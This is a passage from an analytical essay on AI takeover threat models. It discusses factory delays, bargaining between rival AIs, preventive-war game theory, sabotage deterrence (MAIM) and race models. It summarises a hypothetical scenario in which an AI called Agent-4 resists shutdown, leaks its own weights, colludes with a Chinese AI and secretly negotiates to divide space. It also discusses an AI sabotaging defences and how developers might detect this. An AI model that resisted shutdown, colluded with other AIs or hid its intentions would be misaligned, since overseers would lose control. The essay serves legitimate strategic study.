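Davidson replied to Kokotajlo that it seemed fine for a friendly AI to lag the leading one by six months if building factories and taking over would take years anyway. If the leading AI needs 30 months to build its robots and a friendly one reaches the same ability six months later, the friendly AI has two years to help while the leader still depends on people. This is the strongest argument that slow factories give people leverage, but it holds only if a friendly AI exists, has enough chips and can persuade officials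 to trust it over the AI they already use.

Davidson also thought sabotage might expose the leading AI. Its developers could ask it for the 50 most promising defences and have human experts make their own list. A good idea that the experts found and the AI had missed would be some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo compared this to asking outside experts how OpenAI could avoid gaining too much unaccountable power. Their best ideas would probably not match what OpenAI was doing, but few people would conclude that the company was evil. He granted that things would be different if everyone at the AI's company distrusted it. He was imagining leaders who trusted the AI and a few junior employees who didn't, so even a correct warning might not lead to agreement.

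Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to stay widely available. If they are right, the defenders Buterin describes would have good tools, and the concentration of AI that Kokotajlo fears would be less likely. Kapoor and his colleagues think human and organisational change will limit how fast AI has effects, and they call resilience the most neglected defence. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy.

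But slow institutions also delay the people trying to stop an AI. Ministries that take a year to approve a factory may take a year to agree to close one. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that slowing change can buy valuable time, and they treat bottlenecks as a starting point for analysis rather than a conclusion. Building resilience can use that time more directly, by making it less disruptive to switch an AI off. The players in Robot Insurgency wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care. A government with such backups can risk a shutdown on weaker evidence, so it needs less time to agree to one.

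### Bargaining between rival AI systems

If two AI systems are competing and both still need human factories, people may be able to choose the winner. Suppose system A controls 45 percent of the capacity to make robots, system B controls 35 percent and people control 20 percent. Any side or alliance with more than half will win. Neither system can win alone, so both have a reason to offer people something. Once A controls more than half by itself, it no longer needs people's support. If A and B join forces, they have 80 percent and people have nothing to bargain with.

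Lukas Finnveden, who has written about making deals with AIs, thought misaligned superintelligences would probably make a deal with each other and divide the spoils. In the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, another reader suggested that one of three AIs might instead help people defeat the other two in return for 80 percent of all future resources, well above the third it could expect from an equal split among the AIs.

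People might need to offer much less than that. If a joint takeover had a 70 percent chance of success, a one-third share would be worth about 23 percent of future resources to each AI, so a reliable offer of 25 percent would be better. But if an AI thought there was only an even chance that people would keep their word, people would have to offer it nearly 47 percent. These figures assume that the AI values each additional unit of resources equally. Davidson pointed out that some AIs might want much less, in which case a small group of people could offer them enough.

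He also asked why AIs should trust one another more than they trust people. People have courts and laws they are committed to upholding, whereas AIs planning a takeover would be breaking the law and lying to seize power. Revolutionaries often turn on each other for similar reasons. And a single AI that accepted a human offer could report all the others. Finnveden answered that instead of relying on promises, the AIs might arrange for each to keep some power over the others afterwards. He thought it less than 50 percent likely that people would make large offers, even if such offers could prevent a takeover. He also doubted that people could tell which AI was telling the truth if two far more intelligent systems accused each other.

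While a superintelligence still needs people's factories, they can trade with it in small steps. They could deliver chips month by month and stop if the AI broke its side of the agreement. This partly answers the objection that people couldn't enforce any deal with a superintelligence, which would betray them as soon as they stopped being useful. The protection disappears when the AI can make its own chips, so people would have to use the earlier months to get something that lasts, such as a trustworthy way to inspect both systems or a limit on the robots each may build.

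People can also lose their bargaining position without collusion, if one rival wins. For decades, Native nations in eastern North America got trade goods and gifts from both Britain and France, because each empire wanted their support or at least their neutrality. Britain conquered French Canada in 1760, and its commander, Jeffery Amherst, soon cut back the gifts and restricted the supply of gunpowder. The nations still had their warriors and much of their land, but Britain no longer had to outbid France for their support.

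## Why the delay can bring attack or bargaining

Amherst's policy soon led to war. In the spring of 1763, while they still had powder to fight with, Native nations around the Great Lakes attacked the British and captured eight forts. They failed to take Detroit and Fort Pitt, but Britain recalled Amherst and went back to giving gifts. The nations also had grievances over land, but the shortage of powder was a reason not to wait.

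A long delay gives the losing side time to launch a **preventive attack** before it grows even weaker. Both sides also have time to bargain, although they may have no way to make a bargain last.

### Why a promise of restraint may be worthless

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so some peaceful division should leave both better off. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states fight anyway and found essentially two reasons. States may hide how strong or determined they are to get better terms. Or they may know of a deal that suits both but be unable to rely on each other to keep it, which political scientists call a commitment problem.

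A rising state would often like to promise not to exploit its rival later, and the rival would like to accept, but both know that nobody could enforce the promise once the rising state was dominant. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that this leads to war when the shift in power is large and fast enough. If the shift is small or slow, the rising state can avoid war by giving its rival some of what it has today.

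In a two-period model, two states, one of them declining, divide a prize worth 1 in each period. If the declining state attacks in the first period, the war decides who gets the prize in both periods and destroys a share *c* of it in each. The declining state wins with probability *p*, so attacking is worth 2*p*(1 − *c*) to it on average.

If it waits, the most its rival can give it in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. By the second period, its chance of winning a war has fallen to *q*. The rival then has to offer only what the declining state could expect from fighting, which is *q*(1 − *c*). The declining state therefore attacks if

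2p(1 − c) > 1 + q(1 − c)

which is the same as

(2p − q)(1 − c) > 1

Suppose its later chance is 10 percent and a war destroys a tenth of the prize, so *q* and *c* are both 0.1.

| Chance of winning now (p) | Value of attacking | Most it can get by waiting | (2p − q)(1 − c) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.26 | 1.09 | 1.17 | Attacks |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 1.09 | 0.90 | Waits |
| 0.3 | 0.54 | 1.09 | 0.45 | Waits |

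Both states would do better with a peaceful split than with the war in the first row, which leaves the rising state with 0.54 on average. The split would give the declining state 1.3 and the rising state 0.7. But the rising state would have to hand over 0.3 of the declining state's share in the second period, when it could safely hand over only 0.09. The declining state expects to get only 0.09 then, so it attacks.

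A two-period model understates the stakes if the winner can keep the prize permanently. With ten periods and a war that decides who holds the prize in all of them, the declining state attacks even when its chance of winning is only 30 percent, because fighting is worth 2.7 and waiting is worth 1.81. At 15 percent it still waits. A fall from 70 to 60 percent in a single period would also make it attack.

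The dangerous time is therefore when the outcome is nearly fixed. Before then, the losing side may not expect to lose enough ground to justify a war, and once the contest is decided in the strict sense, an attack gains it nothing. Slow construction can lengthen the dangerous time, because a rival that watches a robot factory go up for a year can see its chances falling and still bomb the site.

Japan was in this position in 1941. Its naval planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 percent of the American fleet's strength that year to about 30 percent by 1944, when the ships the United States had ordered in 1940 would be at sea. An American embargo was also cutting off Japan's oil. Japan attacked before American shipyards had finished the new ships.

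Economic growth alone has seldom shifted power so fast. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts exceedingly rare. Growth that followed Davidson's equation would eventually produce one, but anyone who doubts that AI will speed up growth that much has less reason to worry about a preventive war over growth.

### Whether nuclear weapons remove the reason to attack

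Fearon himself doubts that AI will put a nuclear power in Japan's position. In a chapter for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that even a state with superior AI could not safely invade a country able to destroy some of the invader's cities.

To disarm such a country, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs at about the same time, without having rehearsed the attack under real conditions. Even if the attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, and each strike succeeded or failed independently, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one launcher survived. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command system from outside networks or choose its moves by tossing coins. It could keep submarines in a lake such as Baikal,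 where the ships that hunt them could not go. If missile defences became nearly perfect, it could smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities.

If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that falls behind in AI can still protect what matters most to it. In the formula, its *q* stays high, so it has little reason to attack. He also expects delays between an AI coming up with a weapon and a military being able to use it, because people have to build factories, train soldiers and settle thousands of small decisions. Those delays would give a rival time to adjust.

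Fearon's argument depends on people staying in charge of the weapons. He grants that he would have no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he considers mass mind control fanciful. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AIs gain nearly as much control over leaders by giving them good advice. Fearon also accepts that a state might take dangerous steps to restore its deterrent. Hiding bombs in a rival's cities would be one such step.

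Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND who wrote another chapter, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thinks its deterrent is about to fail has the same motive to attack as one that is right. But he notes that China might prefer to let American companies do the inventing, and then steal the results and put them to better use. In that case, bombing the laboratories would harm China's own plans.

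Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes from a long period in which states have to guess what their rivals' AI can do, so a quick and open race might be more stable. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because companies and states in a hurry neglect safety. If Kreps is right, a slow build-out could add months of guessing, unless each side can see what the other is building.

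### Deterring a bid for dominance with sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed turning the temptation to attack into a deterrent, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and the expectation of sabotage would discourage states from trying. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering an attack. Under MAIM, however, a state would strike before its rival's project succeeded, rather than in retaliation.

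*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that states could carry out the threat. Leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. A powerful state could also block supplies of the best chips for months or years. Slow manufacture makes sabotage more effective because the victim cannot quickly replace what it loses.

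They want states to tell each other which activities would provoke sabotage. A state would start with mild measures and move to severe ones only if its rival continued. Their main example of a forbidden activity is fully autonomous AI research, in which AIs design their successors with little human oversight. They also want inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that the proposal includes limits on a state's own AI development, as well as threats against its rivals.

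Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND objected that the punishment is too weak, because a state loses its AI project whether it gives in to the threat or is sabotaged. If success is worth 100, stopping is worth nothing and sabotage works nine times in ten, racing is still worth 10 on average. The threat then deters the state only if successful sabotage also does other harm worth more than about 11.

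Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and might choose less risky methods to avoid provoking anyone. If it refused all talks, others would know its intentions and could consider stronger steps. These are benefits, but stronger steps against a nuclear power could start the war that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

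David Abecassis worried that autonomous research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years. Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that states cannot see a rival's progress well enough. Hendrycks and Khoja say this is a problem for any race to superintelligence, and that inspections would reduce it. But their deterrent is supposed to persuade states to accept inspections, so at first it would have to work without inspections. Even OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents' attack on Hugging Face, and a foreign spy agency would usually know less than the developer.

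In their essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, since the two are probably only months apart. They also doubt that victims could reliably identify a saboteur. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that autonomous research could turn a small lead into a huge one, and that a state can fear sabotage without knowing who might carry it out.

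A state is also more likely to attack if the attack would destroy less of the prize. Suppose its chance of success is 57 percent now but will be 10 percent later. It would not start a war that destroyed a tenth of the prize, but it would carry out sabotage that destroyed only a hundredth. MAIM might therefore replace a few large wars with many small attacks, any of which could escalate. Sabotage must also happen before a rival has copied a finished model to many places.

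### Surviving the race instead

In April 2026, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller proposed a different strategy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They argue that the United States should give priority to avoiding disaster, whoever leads the race, by making its AI industry better able to survive attacks and developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, also at RAND, similarly favours mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience over threats of preventive war.

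In the formula, resilience could prevent an attack in two ways. If the leading state spreads its data centres across many sites, it might cut its rival's chance of success from 70 to 55 percent, and the rival then does better to wait. If the state that is falling behind has good defences of its own, its chance of success later might rise from 10 to 30 percent, which lowers the left side of the condition from 1.17 to 0.99, just low enough for peace. A government that wants to avoid a preventive attack may therefore have reason to welcome its rival's defences.

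Mueller's earlier chapter lists the drawbacks of defence. A state has to pay for most defences in advance, and a rival can look for the one weak point they leave open. Extra security and duplicate equipment also slow down research.

Rideout and MAIM give almost opposite advice about data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation, because the threat of sabotage works only while the projects are vulnerable. Frelinger and Mueller want the industry to withstand attacks. Either arrangement might be stable once it exists, but protecting vulnerable data centres takes years of construction. A rival that sees the work begin knows its chance to attack is running out. Hardening both sides' data centres at a similar pace would reduce the danger of an attack, if the governments could agree to it.

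### Two models of whether to race

Whether states get into this position depends partly on why they race in the first place. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled two countries that each choose between careful and accelerated development. The country that reaches AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the careful country has a chance *x* of being first, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected loss *d* from accidents, misuse or war. Accelerating against a careful rival pays if

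(0.5 − x)(A − B) > d

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, so the left side is 2, and suppose the expected loss is 1. If neither country accelerates, each gets 6. If only one accelerates, it gets 7 and the other gets 3. Both therefore accelerate and get 5 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither accelerated.

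If the expected loss is 3, a country that accelerates alone gets only 5, so two careful countries have no reason to change. But if each expects the other to race, both will still race and get 3. They need a way to convince each other that they are being careful.

Slow factories could move countries from the first situation to the second. If a rival can copy the AI while the leader is still building robots, being second is less disastrous. Raising *B* from 2 to 7 cuts the left side to 0.75, so an expected loss of 1 is enough to make restraint stable. Slow factories would have the opposite effect if the leader could use the time to shut its rival out for good.

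Abraham and colleagues also considered a race over many rounds, with AGI possible in any round. Cooperation is easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. Each country can then threaten to race if the other does, provided it can detect cheating. If both know which round will be last, neither has a reason to hold back in that round. That removes the reason to hold back in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

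*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a gloomier result. In its basic model of the United States and China, mutual cooperation brings the most growth, but each country chooses to sabotage the other. Powerful new weapons, repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike make the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes shared risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse or loss of control of AI.

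Both results depend on how the countries value the outcomes. Abraham and colleagues assume two identical countries that agree about the risks, and they note that real governments may disagree. A government that sees little danger in racing will keep racing even if its rival would gladly stop.

### A treaty made in weeks and enforced after a year

Steven's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) describes a race that ends in a deal. It modifies *AI 2027* by giving OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind it and by having Agent-4 resist when people try to shut it down.

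In the autumn of 2027, Agent-4 secretly lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and forms an alliance with China's leading AI, later named Deep-2. The American president orders Agent-4 shut down. In November, Agent-4 leaks its weights onto the internet and offers its services to other governments, and more than a dozen countries start using it. Meanwhile, the United States gives most of OpenBrain's computing power to a competitor, Elaris Labs, whose AI, Elara-3, is on the side of people.

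Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate their chance of taking over the world at only 10 percent, and they expect it to fall as Elara-3 improves. They have helped provoke a crisis in which Iran attacks an Elaris data centre with drones and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response. When the United States reacts with restraint, the two AIs offer Elara-3 a deal.

Deep-2 will get half of all space beyond Earth and Agent-4 a quarter. Elara-3 will look after the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies, and the two misaligned AIs will leave Earth alone. The White House accepts. Other governments learn only of a treaty to control AI. The three AIs will design a new one, Consensus-1, to enforce the public treaty and the secret deal.

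The terms are surprisingly good for two AIs that would probably lose a war. If the Americans had a 90 percent chance of winning all of space, a quarter would be worth more to them than fighting only if war destroyed over 72 percent of what they hoped to win. The scenario's explanation is that Elara-3 and the people it represents dread mass death and would rather have a secure share than gamble for everything. Agent-4 and Deep-2 care less about the risk of destruction, which strengthens their threat.

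The AIs settle the terms in December but cannot enforce them yet. Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and the new chips must be unable to run anything else. Making enough of them will take nearly a year. Until then, either side might gain by cheating. The Americans could secretly improve Elara-3 until it could defeat the others, or Agent-4 could keep making biological weapons.

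Governments therefore shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power. They cut the fast connections between chips in the data centres that remain open, so that nobody can train a new AI there. Intelligence agencies try to keep hidden computing power below 5 percent of the world total. Even at that limit, hidden computing power would be half as much as the 10 percent still running openly, and its owners could leave the fast connections in place.

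The first new chips arrive in the spring of 2028, and Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips by the end of the year. Until then the deal could collapse at any time, so the longer the chips take to make, the more likely it is to fail. If the chance of collapse were 5 percent each month, the deal would have about a 54 percent chance of lasting a year. If factories could make the chips in three months, it would have an 86 percent chance of lasting until they were done.

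People get peace, Earth and eventually a share of space. They also get an economy in disarray, severe surveillance and, for three quarters of space, no second chance. The shutdown would do more damage if AI companies had not been using most of their chips for research, with only 13 percent of the computing power serving outside customers. The gains are very unequal. Chinese leaders accept a treaty without knowing its secret terms, and the American side later overthrows them.

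The AI Futures Project doubts parts of its own story. Kokotajlo finds the upheaval followed by a grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he says similar things happen quite often in the project's war games. He thinks the United States might instead have kept racing and won, or a world war might have followed. Steven thinks the deal could plausibly fail, and chose the version where it holds largely because that was easier to model. He is also more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues.

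Other parts of the story depend on technology that may not work in time. Inspectors need a reliable way to recognise Agent-4 on a server, which Steven calls highly uncertain. He says the physical controls succeed only because people invested in them beforehand. Even the AIs are not fully confident that Consensus-1 will honour the deal. Steven tried endings without it and ran into problems, but he cannot tell whether those problems reflect something about the world or his own lack of imagination.

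### Inspections, small steps and hostages

Inspections can show that a rival is keeping its promise today, but not that it will do so when it is strong enough to ignore the inspectors. They are most useful when cheating takes longer than noticing it and responding. For example, the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited the country's equipment and material so that making enough fuel for one bomb would take about a year instead of two or three months, which gave other countries time to react.

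Slow construction likewise helps inspectors find new chip plants or robot factories, but it does much less to help them find software. A state with hidden chips might make decisive progress in weeks, and a data centre that designs weapons can look just like one that serves customers. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that checking how states use AI would require access to their military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI, for example by giving it different hardware. The treaty chips in the scenario use a similar idea, but someone has to make them first.

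Both sides could also exchange concessions in small steps, such as replacing one batch of old chips at a time. Suppose a state could gain 10 by cheating once and expects to gain 3 from each remaining step. It gains more by staying honest while four steps remain, but not when only three remain. Its rival can foresee the cheating and may stop sooner, so both need some benefit that continues after the last step, such as trade. The steps must also be small enough that no single one changes the balance of power much. Powell traced disputes over such concessions to the same commitment problem as preventive war, since a state that gives up chips today may have less to bargain with tomorrow.

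In the scenario, gradual replacement would suit robots and factories better than AI research. If the three AIs had left most data centres running until new chips arrived, one side might have built a superintelligence before the second batch arrived. Shutting nearly everything down at once costs far more, but it removes that opportunity.

A hostage can keep both sides to an agreement during the delay if it is worth more than either could gain by cheating. Medieval rulers sometimes sent their sons to live at a rival's court until they had carried out a treaty. Fearon describes nuclear powers as mutual hostages, because each can destroy the other's cities. States could create further hostages by putting some of their most valuable data centres on each other's territory, although a state that expected to win permanent dominance might be willing to lose them.

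An AI is harder to hold hostage because it can keep copies elsewhere, but it can still give up something it needs. Agent-4 and Deep-2 stay loyal to each other partly because neither can seize power alone. This works only while the dependence lasts, as with an AI that still needs human factories. After that, the agreement needs another means of enforcement, which in the scenario is Consensus-1. Once Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips, the outcome for everyone depends on whether its designers gave it the right goals.
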